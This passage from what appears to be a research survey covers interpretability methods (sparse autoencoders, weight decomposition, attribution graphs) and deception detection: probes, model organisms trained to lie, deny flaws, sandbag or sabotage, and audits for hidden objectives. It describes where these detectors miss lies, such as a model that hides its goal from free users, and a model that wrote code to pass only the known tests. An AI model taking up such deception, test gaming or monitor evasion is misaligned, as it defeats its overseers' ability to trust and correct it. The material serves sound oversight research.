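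Delisle and Tan found that in the models with the most dominant single direction, the features most important to the model's predictions were especially likely to be unmatched. They ranked features by how much the predictions worsened when they switched each one off. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

Massive activations cause this as well. An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one feature that points along it, or with several features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. There are infinitely many such combinations, and each SAE learns a different one. Switching off one feature in a combination does a lot of damage because the others no longer cancel, so the feature looks important even though it is an accident of training. Delisle and Tan tried to switch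 a model between "is" and "are" using features from the top 50, and never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they left out the features aligned with the dominant direction, they succeeded in 32% of cases on Pythia-1.4B and in 4–9% on the other two.

After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the training data, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in the affected models. The improvement was limited to the top of the ranking, and across all features still only 44–68% had a match. They also mention work by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the disagreement look less serious, because different SAEs tend to cover the same regions of the activation space even if they divide those regions differently.

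That is somewhat reassuring about reconstruction, but less so about safety. An auditor looking for a deception feature depends on how the SAE divides concepts into features. One SAE might have a single feature for deception, while another might split it among several features with unrelated labels. An auditor who trained only one SAE would not know which kind she had. Training several and comparing them would help, but would multiply the compute needed.

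The usual measurements can miss a large change in features. In one experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the strength of active features. The proportion of top features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

### Decomposing the weights instead

All these problems arise from building a second network to imitate the activations of the first. Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap don't need a second network because they study neurons, which are parts of the model itself. Another way to avoid building one is to take apart the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how each layer transforms its input.

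Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the most developed of these methods, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Four of the team's eight members work at Goodfire. A layer stores its weights in tables of numbers called matrices, and VPD writes each matrix *W* as a sum of very simple ones:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + … + Δ

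Each piece responds to one direction *v* in its input and produces one direction *u* in its output. For example, a piece might respond to Los Angeles and produce California. Δ contains whatever the pieces fail to capture, so the pieces and Δ always add up to the original matrix. Training pushes Δ to be small.

A matrix can be written as such a sum in endless ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one that matches how the model works. VPD looks for a sum in which the model needs only a few pieces at a time. For each input, it works out which pieces are necessary, then checks that the output stays the same when others are fully or partly removed. An earlier version removed pieces at random, whereas VPD searches for the combination whose removal would do the most damage. This test is much harder to pass by luck, so the method is less likely to produce pieces that seem unnecessary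 only because they cancel out, as the unstable SAE features did.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the resulting pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less often split a single concept into many fine variants. VPD also works on the attention mechanism, which the attribution graphs described earlier leave unexplained, and it found attention operations spread across several heads. As a demonstration, the team rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

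This is a tiny model by current standards, and nobody knows yet whether the method will work on a large one. Other researchers are trying to reduce the compute the approach needs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) links the pieces of the weights to features in the activations in order to handle larger models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) converts a model's weights into units with few connections between them, and one version needs no text.

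Working without text could matter a great deal for rare behaviour. Charbel-Raphaël worried that an SAE trained on text without a sleeper agent's trigger would miss the bad behaviour. The weights that produce the behaviour are in the model whether or not the trigger appears, so a decomposition that adds up to the whole model must contain them somewhere among its pieces or in Δ.

Researchers might not recognise the weights behind a trigger, even if VPD's pieces include them. VPD judges which pieces are necessary by running the model on text. It searches for the worst-case choice of pieces to remove, but it doesn't search for worst-case inputs. On ordinary text, the weights behind the trigger would therefore look like pieces the model never needs. A researcher could list and study these pieces, but would have to work out what they do without an example of the model using them.

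## Whether traced circuits match what the model computes

Two different computations can produce the same output, so a traced circuit can have low reconstruction error without being faithful to the model's computation. Researchers therefore need to test its faithfulness separately.

### How researchers trace a circuit

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

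*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already traced circuits with per-layer transcoders, which each imitate a single processing block. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the activations at one layer but can contribute to the output of every later block too. For the third block, the prediction is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

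Here *a*₁ lists the strengths of the features in the first layer, and the matrix *D*₁₃ turns them into a contribution to the third block's output. The other terms do the same for features in the second and third layers. Training works much as it does for an SAE, with the errors summed over all layers.

The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same concept in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders record each repetition as a new step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder used only features in the first layer.

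The team then adjusts the replacement model to one prompt. They hold the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others, at their values in the original model. They do the same with the normalisation factors, which rescale the model's activations. Finally, they add error nodes to make up the remaining difference from the original.

Holding attention and normalisation fixed also makes influences easy to calculate. The direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and the influences on a feature add together. The attribution graph shows each influence as an arrow.

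Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the important ones, the team puts the sizes of the direct influences in a matrix *A*, scaled so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. *A*² then contains the influences that pass through one intermediate node, *A*³ those that pass through two, and so on. The total influence is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The team uses these totals to decide which nodes to prune, and also drops the weakest arrows between the rest, which typically leaves about one arrow in 500. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

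The graph for 36+59 has separate routes for the last digit and the size of the answer. On the last-digit route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and one group represents a sum near 92. Combining that estimate with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

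Finally, the team tested this account in Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 weakened the last-digit route, left the size route mostly intact, and led Haiku to confidently answer 98. That looks as though Haiku had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have produced 92, and Haiku answered 91. The team warns against reading much into the exact numbers. The experiment is good evidence that the two routes are separate, but much weaker evidence about how each one works in detail.

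### How much the graphs account for

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%. Both errors are averages over the outputs of the processing blocks, so they aren't comparable with the figures for SAEs trained on a single layer. Errors also build up as one approximate block feeds the next, which helps explain why the replacement model so often predicted a different next token from the original.

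Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features as opposed to error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the direct input to the important nodes comes from features or the prompt. The replacement score is stricter, measuring how much of the influence on the answer researchers can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

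On one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via" (the answer is "telephone"), the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored almost the same on completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average.

The two scores differ largely because the paths differ in length. If features supply 80% of the influence at each step, the traceable share after *n* steps is 0.8ⁿ. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Combining those lengths with the completeness scores gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. The match is partly luck, since the lengths come from another prompt, but the calculation shows why long chains of reasoning are hard to trace. At 80% per step, only about a tenth of the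 influence would still be traceable after ten steps.

Better reconstruction doesn't always lead to better graphs. In their joint overview of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report adding a direct connection from input to output to GPT-2's per-layer transcoders. This reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score. Training the transcoders together brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but didn't improve the score either. A laboratory that tracked only reconstruction error or output agreement would have recorded progress in both cases.

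The scores also don't measure whether a researcher learns anything from a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a wide range of Haiku's behaviour and estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. They present their published examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect.

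### What the graphs leave out

Attention accounts for some of the missing three quarters. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". It probably does this by finding the word that followed "Aunt" the last time, but the graph omits that step and shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model repeated it. Older methods could explain this behaviour, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is in some ways a step backwards.

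Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly answered that the Second World War ended in 1945, the graph traced the letter "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team then found three features that seem to mark the correct option and showed that these mattered, but could only guess how they direct attention. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for deception, because attention may determine whether a model tells the truth or lies.

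Error nodes can hide just as much. In another example, a user asked Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, and scrambled the spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, and the features for refusal were visible in the graph, but nearly everything on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace what had led the model to refuse. A transcoder learns mostly from ordinary text, so it should do worst on unusual text like this, which is common in attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

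The graphs also include only active features by default, but a model's behaviour can depend on a feature that stays inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them. A familiar name can suppress them, which sometimes leads the model to make up an answer. To explain such a mistake, a researcher has to find out why these features were inactive, but tens of millions of other features are inactive too. The team found the relevant ones by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin". A similar comparison might reveal that a model lies by suppressing features that would otherwise make it admit something, but researchers would first need a prompt on which it lies and a comparable one on which it doesn't.

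Pruning also removes information, though researchers can choose how much. One graph had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. The labels people give to the remaining nodes are harder to control. For two-digit addition, the team could check a feature against all 10,000 possible problems, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary examples. For instance, they had labelled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels for the many subtle variations of refusal to be much worse. Deception would presumably be at least as hard to label, since nobody can list all its cases.

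### The right answer by a different route

Even a graph with no error nodes could misrepresent the mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks he and others underestimated this danger when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a model's activations contain, and a poor description may be unhelpful without being false. But a transcoder replaces a computation, so it can reproduce every output it was trained on and still work differently from the model.

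Olah's example is a model that computes absolute values, turning −3 into 3 and leaving 3 alone. It does this for each number in a list separately, using ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned this solution. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature that detected the whole list and output a memorised answer, although the original model had memorised nothing. The transcoder's training penalises active features, and memorising let it handle the repeated list with one active feature instead of three.

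Small changes to the input reveal the memorised feature. Changing the first number affects only the first output in the original model, but it can affect all three in the transcoder because they all depend on that feature. Olah therefore trained the transcoder to match the original model's response to small input changes as well as its outputs, and the memorised feature disappeared. He calls the work very preliminary and has low confidence in it, partly because superposition may make it undesirable to match a real model's responses exactly.

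He also points out that a transcoder can differ only so much from the model's computation, since it has to predict the correct result at every layer. Two sorting programs that held the same data in memory after each step would probably be the same program. But this constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because features in an early layer can directly write the results of later layers.

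*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The model checks whether exactly one of its first two inputs and exactly one of its last two are true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly, so a two-step calculation looked like a single step. The usual sparsity penalty encourages this, because a feature that is already active can contribute to later layers while adding little to the penalty.

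The evidence that cross-layer transcoders create false shortcuts when tracing real language models is preliminary. If they do, this would affect the results that matter most for safety, since an auditor wants to see the steps between a prompt and an answer. For example, the graph of Haiku's answer to the Dallas question has a shortcut straight to Austin, as Gemma's did. The shortcut may well be real, but the transcoder could also have created it.

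Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated). The agreement got much worse over the following layers, and the replacement model was especially bad at predicting how large the effects would be.

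Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they had lower reconstruction error and more interpretable features. The decline was mild for the direction of the effects and larger for their size, which the team suspects is because it held normalisation fixed. This is one of the clearest cases in the field of the usual measures improving while faithfulness did not, though the result comes from one small model. The team hopes that training transcoders directly for faithfulness would help.

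The addition example raises a similar doubt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and add them using trigonometry. The attribution graph for 36+59 contains no helix, only lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders learn to preserve information but not its geometry, so they may have split a smooth helix into many separate features.

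The lookup features are probably not a pure invention, because the model needs an intermediate step of some kind. Both neurons and transcoder features add up their inputs and become active when the total is high enough. Suppose a feature received *p*(1) or *p*(2) from the first number and *q*(3) or *q*(4) from the second. Then

[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

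If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals on the left are high, so at least one on the right must be high too. The feature would then wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't pick out sums of 5 in one step. This shows that there must be a step between reading the digits and finding the sum, but not whether lookup features or trigonometry describes that step better. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely describe the same method, but someone with only the graph would probably never have thought of a helix.

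### Whether one behaviour has one circuit

Researchers found the IOI circuit by averaging over many prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", assuming that GPT-2 handles them all the same way.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They wrote 3,000 prompts using 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and gave them to GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Their method doesn't use a replacement model. For each attention head that contributes to the answer, it searches earlier components for a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head attending to the same word, then traces those signals back in turn. They traced only prompts that the model answered correctly.

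Each of the three models had more than one circuit for the task. GPT-2's circuits fell into two families according to which name came first. Pythia is a similar model of similar size, but its circuits depended mainly on the wording. Gemma's circuits showed a weaker pattern and seemed to vary with finer details of the prompt. The families were clearest when the comparison included the signals passing between components as well as the components themselves. Two circuits that look alike in a diagram may therefore pass different information between their components.

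Some of this variation could be noise from the tracing method, but noise wouldn't sort the prompts by name order or wording as neatly as in GPT-2 and Pythia. Franco and colleagues suggest studying one typical circuit from each family, which seems sensible for a task whose prompts researchers can generate at will. This would be harder for deception, because a circuit traced in one test might not be the one the model uses for a differently worded request, and researchers can't sample every family of situations in which a model might deceive.

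Transcoders can make two graphs look different even if the model did the same thing both times. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the prompts. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew.

The circuit researchers find also depends on the method they use. Researchers at Goodfire used cross-layer transcoders to study how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Their explanation differed somewhat from that of an earlier study, and involved many features that each applied to a narrow range of years. One feature promoted even numbers after odd years, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders learn.

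Faithfulness scores don't settle such disagreements, because they depend on how researchers calculate them. To disable everything outside a circuit, researchers can set the other components to zero, to their average values (as Gao's team does), or to their values on a different prompt. Miller and others, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that the scores are highly sensitive to seemingly unimportant changes in this procedure. A high score therefore means little unless it stays high under several reasonable versions of the test.

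Independent replication gives more reason for confidence. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs, EleutherAI released another, and Goodfire built its own version. Researchers using these tools on small Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models reproduced many of Anthropic's findings and found new mechanisms. For instance, a small Llama model has features that track where clauses end. It uses them to interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the start of the next clause. Altering these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

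These replications make it unlikely that the results are specific to one company's model or code. They are weaker evidence that the circuits match what the model computes, because most of the groups used the same kind of transcoder, so their results would share its distortions. Comparing transcoders with a different approach, such as Franco and colleagues' method, would test this better.

### What interventions can confirm

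A claim about one step can be true even if the rest of the graph is incomplete, and researchers can test it by changing the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Haiku's answer to "the capital of the state containing Dallas". Suppressing the Texas features weakened the features for saying "Austin". They then suppressed Texas and activated California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The evidence doesn't depend on explaining the error nodes or how attention retrieved the word "Dallas".

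The method has also confirmed a simple form of planning. Asked to continue a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change at other positions had no effect. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The experiment doesn't show whether Haiku sometimes doesn't plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

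Some successful interventions are uninformative. If the graph has an arrow from one feature to another, suppressing the first will almost always weaken the second, because the experiment holds attention fixed and the arrow comes from the same calculation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore care more about effects further along. In the addition example, suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the lookup feature they feed directly, but the useful result is that it also changed the answer. Success was also more likely because the team often had to push features to several times their normal strength in the opposite direction, and usually reported the layer at which the intervention had the largest effect.

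A broader test on 20 prompts depended less on such choices. The team switched off every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so features with a large predicted influence usually had a large real one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses another helpful control, repeating an intervention with the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers. If suppressing random features changed the answer just as much, the original result would be little evidence that the Texas or California features had a specific role.

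An intervention can also make a real cause look more important than it is. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When the team suppressed the features for reward-model biases, the model answered "vegetables". The attribution graph suggested that the goal's contribution to the original answer was quite weak, even though suppressing those features changed it. Most of the support came from ordinary recipe features, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate.

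In this case the team knew about the hidden goal beforehand and could look for its features. They think that without such knowledge their method might catch a problem by luck, but that there is "a very significant likelihood" it would miss the computation that matters for safety.

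## Detecting deception when the answer is known

The researchers who traced the model's preference for chocolate knew about its hidden goal before they started. In a fairer test, one group plants or collects the lies, and a detector or a second group has to find them. Because the first group knows which answers are lies, it can count how many a method catches and how often it wrongly flags an honest answer.

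### Probes for instructed lies

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an influential linear probe for strategic deception. A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers. Apollo had Llama 3.3 70B process short factual statements, some after an instruction to be honest and some after an instruction to deceive. Apollo cut off each statement five words before its end and trained the probe to distinguish the two groups using the activations on the last five remaining tokens.

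Apollo then applied the probe to different situations, such as a simulation in which a bot trades on inside information and has to report to its boss. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. That is still a good result for a classifier trained on fragments of general knowledge, but it means the probe missed about 27% of deceptive answers rather than at most 4%.

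Many studies report a different measure, AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still miss most lies at a tolerable false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

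The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while GLM processed the transcripts. The result therefore shows what GLM could recognise in the text, not what Gemini computed while writing it.

Probes can also learn accidental properties of their training examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that ordinary training produced fragile deception probes for Google's Gemma 3 models, and that this seemed worse in larger models. Training on examples in more varied styles raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models. The fragility seems to have come from narrow training data, which researchers can fix.

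### Lies that training puts into a model

A dangerous model's prompt would not contain an instruction to lie. To get closer to that case, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. All 13 are versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some make up citations about AI safety, some deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, and some assume the user is a woman (or a man). They deny all this when asked.

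To make each organism, the team wrote a prompt describing the flaw, collected Qwen's responses to it, had another model edit them slightly, and trained Qwen on the edited responses without the prompt. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed it believed something else. They also tested some of the beliefs indirectly. One organism, asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, used the feminine "contente", although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.6 acted on their belief in 78% of such tests.

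For comparison, the team used lies that the model was instructed to tell. Most were wrong answers to trivia questions that it could answer correctly. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained lies | AUROC, instructed → trained lies |
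|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

If Apollo's probe raised false alarms on 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that the activations contained some evidence of lying, so part of the problem was the threshold, which was chosen on ordinary chat.

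The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the team produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, Apollo's probe was already close to chance, which suggests it doesn't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

GPT-5.5 Pro did much better than any of these, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, by reading the organisms' written reasoning along with their answers. The comparison favours it, since the team had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Such a judge would also be less useful with models that write down less of their thinking.

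Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results from probes in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), which tested the same seven types of flaw in organisms built on Qwen 3.6. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. Their most flexible probe reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, while Apollo's reads one layer. They asked each organism about its hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. It denied both, and the probe had to separate the false denials from the true ones without access to the model's reasoning.

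The team added an eighth organism of its own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. As in Cooney and colleagues' test, a lie counted only if it was visible in the reasoning, which may have made the task easier.

A much simpler method did as well as the probe on these organisms. Researchers can ask a model whether it responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies. This method doesn't require access to the activations, and its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

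Probes did have an advantage in detecting sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary task along with a secret instruction to do something else. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotaging steps than a large language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The team chose the thresholds on the test data, so the probe might raise more false alarms in real use.

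The eighth organism steers business customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, an invented company, and behaves normally for users of the free service. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt described a business customer, but only 2%, no better than chance, when it described a free user. The team suggests that the model plays a different character for free users, and that this character in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. This resembles Hubinger's cleaning robot, which has no plan for the jungle until it gets there. An auditor who tested only the free service could therefore find no sign of deception, even with a probe that works very well for business customers.

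### What sparse autoencoders added

All the probes described so far learned from labelled examples. SAEs don't need labels, and researchers hoped they would also make better detectors. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to detect users' harmful intent, which is easier to label than deception. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing. The test prompts included unfamiliar tricks for getting round the model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

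A linear probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

Some of the missing information about harmful intent was in the part of the model's activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's performance on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE trained further on chat.

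The comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. An SAE feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and the team corrected this before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks. The team also can't tell whether the SAEs missed a concept the model has or whether "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts.

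Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Apollo also found that linear probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting deception. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares the two on a range of classification tasks and finds that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. These results are strong evidence against using an SAE to detect something researchers can already label, but they don't show whether SAEs can help find a flaw nobody has thought of.

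### Audits for an unknown flaw

In March 2025, Anthropic published a test of this harder task, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This is the audit Amodei cited. One model and four teams are too few to show how much interpretability tools contributed, and researchers can't rerun the audit with people who already know the answer.

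A later exercise was less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team searched ten model organisms for those that deliberately underperformed. Black-box access, which shows auditors only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify them. SAEs and probes showed promise, but researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming. The researchers caution that this isn't strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

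To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, all from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making up citations. Four models have each flaw. Two learned it from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The team then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger one for the other.

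The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its flaw. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which does not use the audited model's activations. With this tool, a second model writes many varied openings for a text, and the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format. The continuations can reveal information that the audited model has learned to withhold in conversation.

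Tools that read or change activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often produced false confessions, which wasted the agent's time.

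SAEs did occasionally lead the agent to a flaw. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it used features related to regulation and criticism of government to guide its questions. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the black-box tools.

A tool can also find useful evidence that the agent fails to interpret. In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE pointed to features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents might make better use of such evidence. If so, the poor record of interpretability tools here is partly due to the agent.

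A newer method, described in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains a small add-on that gets a model to report flawed behaviour it learned in training. It succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits, while the best tool that reads or changes activations reached 44%. The paper reports 53% for the next-best method of any kind, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the new method's lead over black-box methods may be very small.

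### What makes an answer deceptive

All these results depend on correct labels. To label an answer as deceptive, a researcher has to claim that the model believed something else and meant to mislead. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples where anyone can make these claims confidently.

In strategic deception, a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect's body deceives predators, but the insect has no strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand what its owner will think, or it may just have learned that whining gets it outside. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned a response too. The same may be true of sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they see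 a trigger. Anthropic found in 2024 that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave, but the probes may have detected a trained reflex rather than strategic deception.

Researchers can try to distinguish strategy from habit by changing the situation. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The equivalent test for a model is to change what the person it is talking to seems to know and see whether the model adapts.

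Role-play makes it harder to label responses as deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but also wrote stage directions for itself, such as snapping to attention. MASK would count this as dishonest, though the model seems to be writing fiction. When researchers asked Gemini who would most likely write prompts like these, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

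A prompt may also change what a model believes. When told "You are Qwen", Gemini insisted that it was Qwen even under questioning, but it did not do so when told to pretend to be Qwen. The first prompt seems to have misled Gemini about its own identity, in which case its answers were mistaken but honest. This is a problem for tests that establish a model's belief in one context and assume it holds in another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one such test, in which a model counts as deceptive if it changes its answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity once the context suggests harm.

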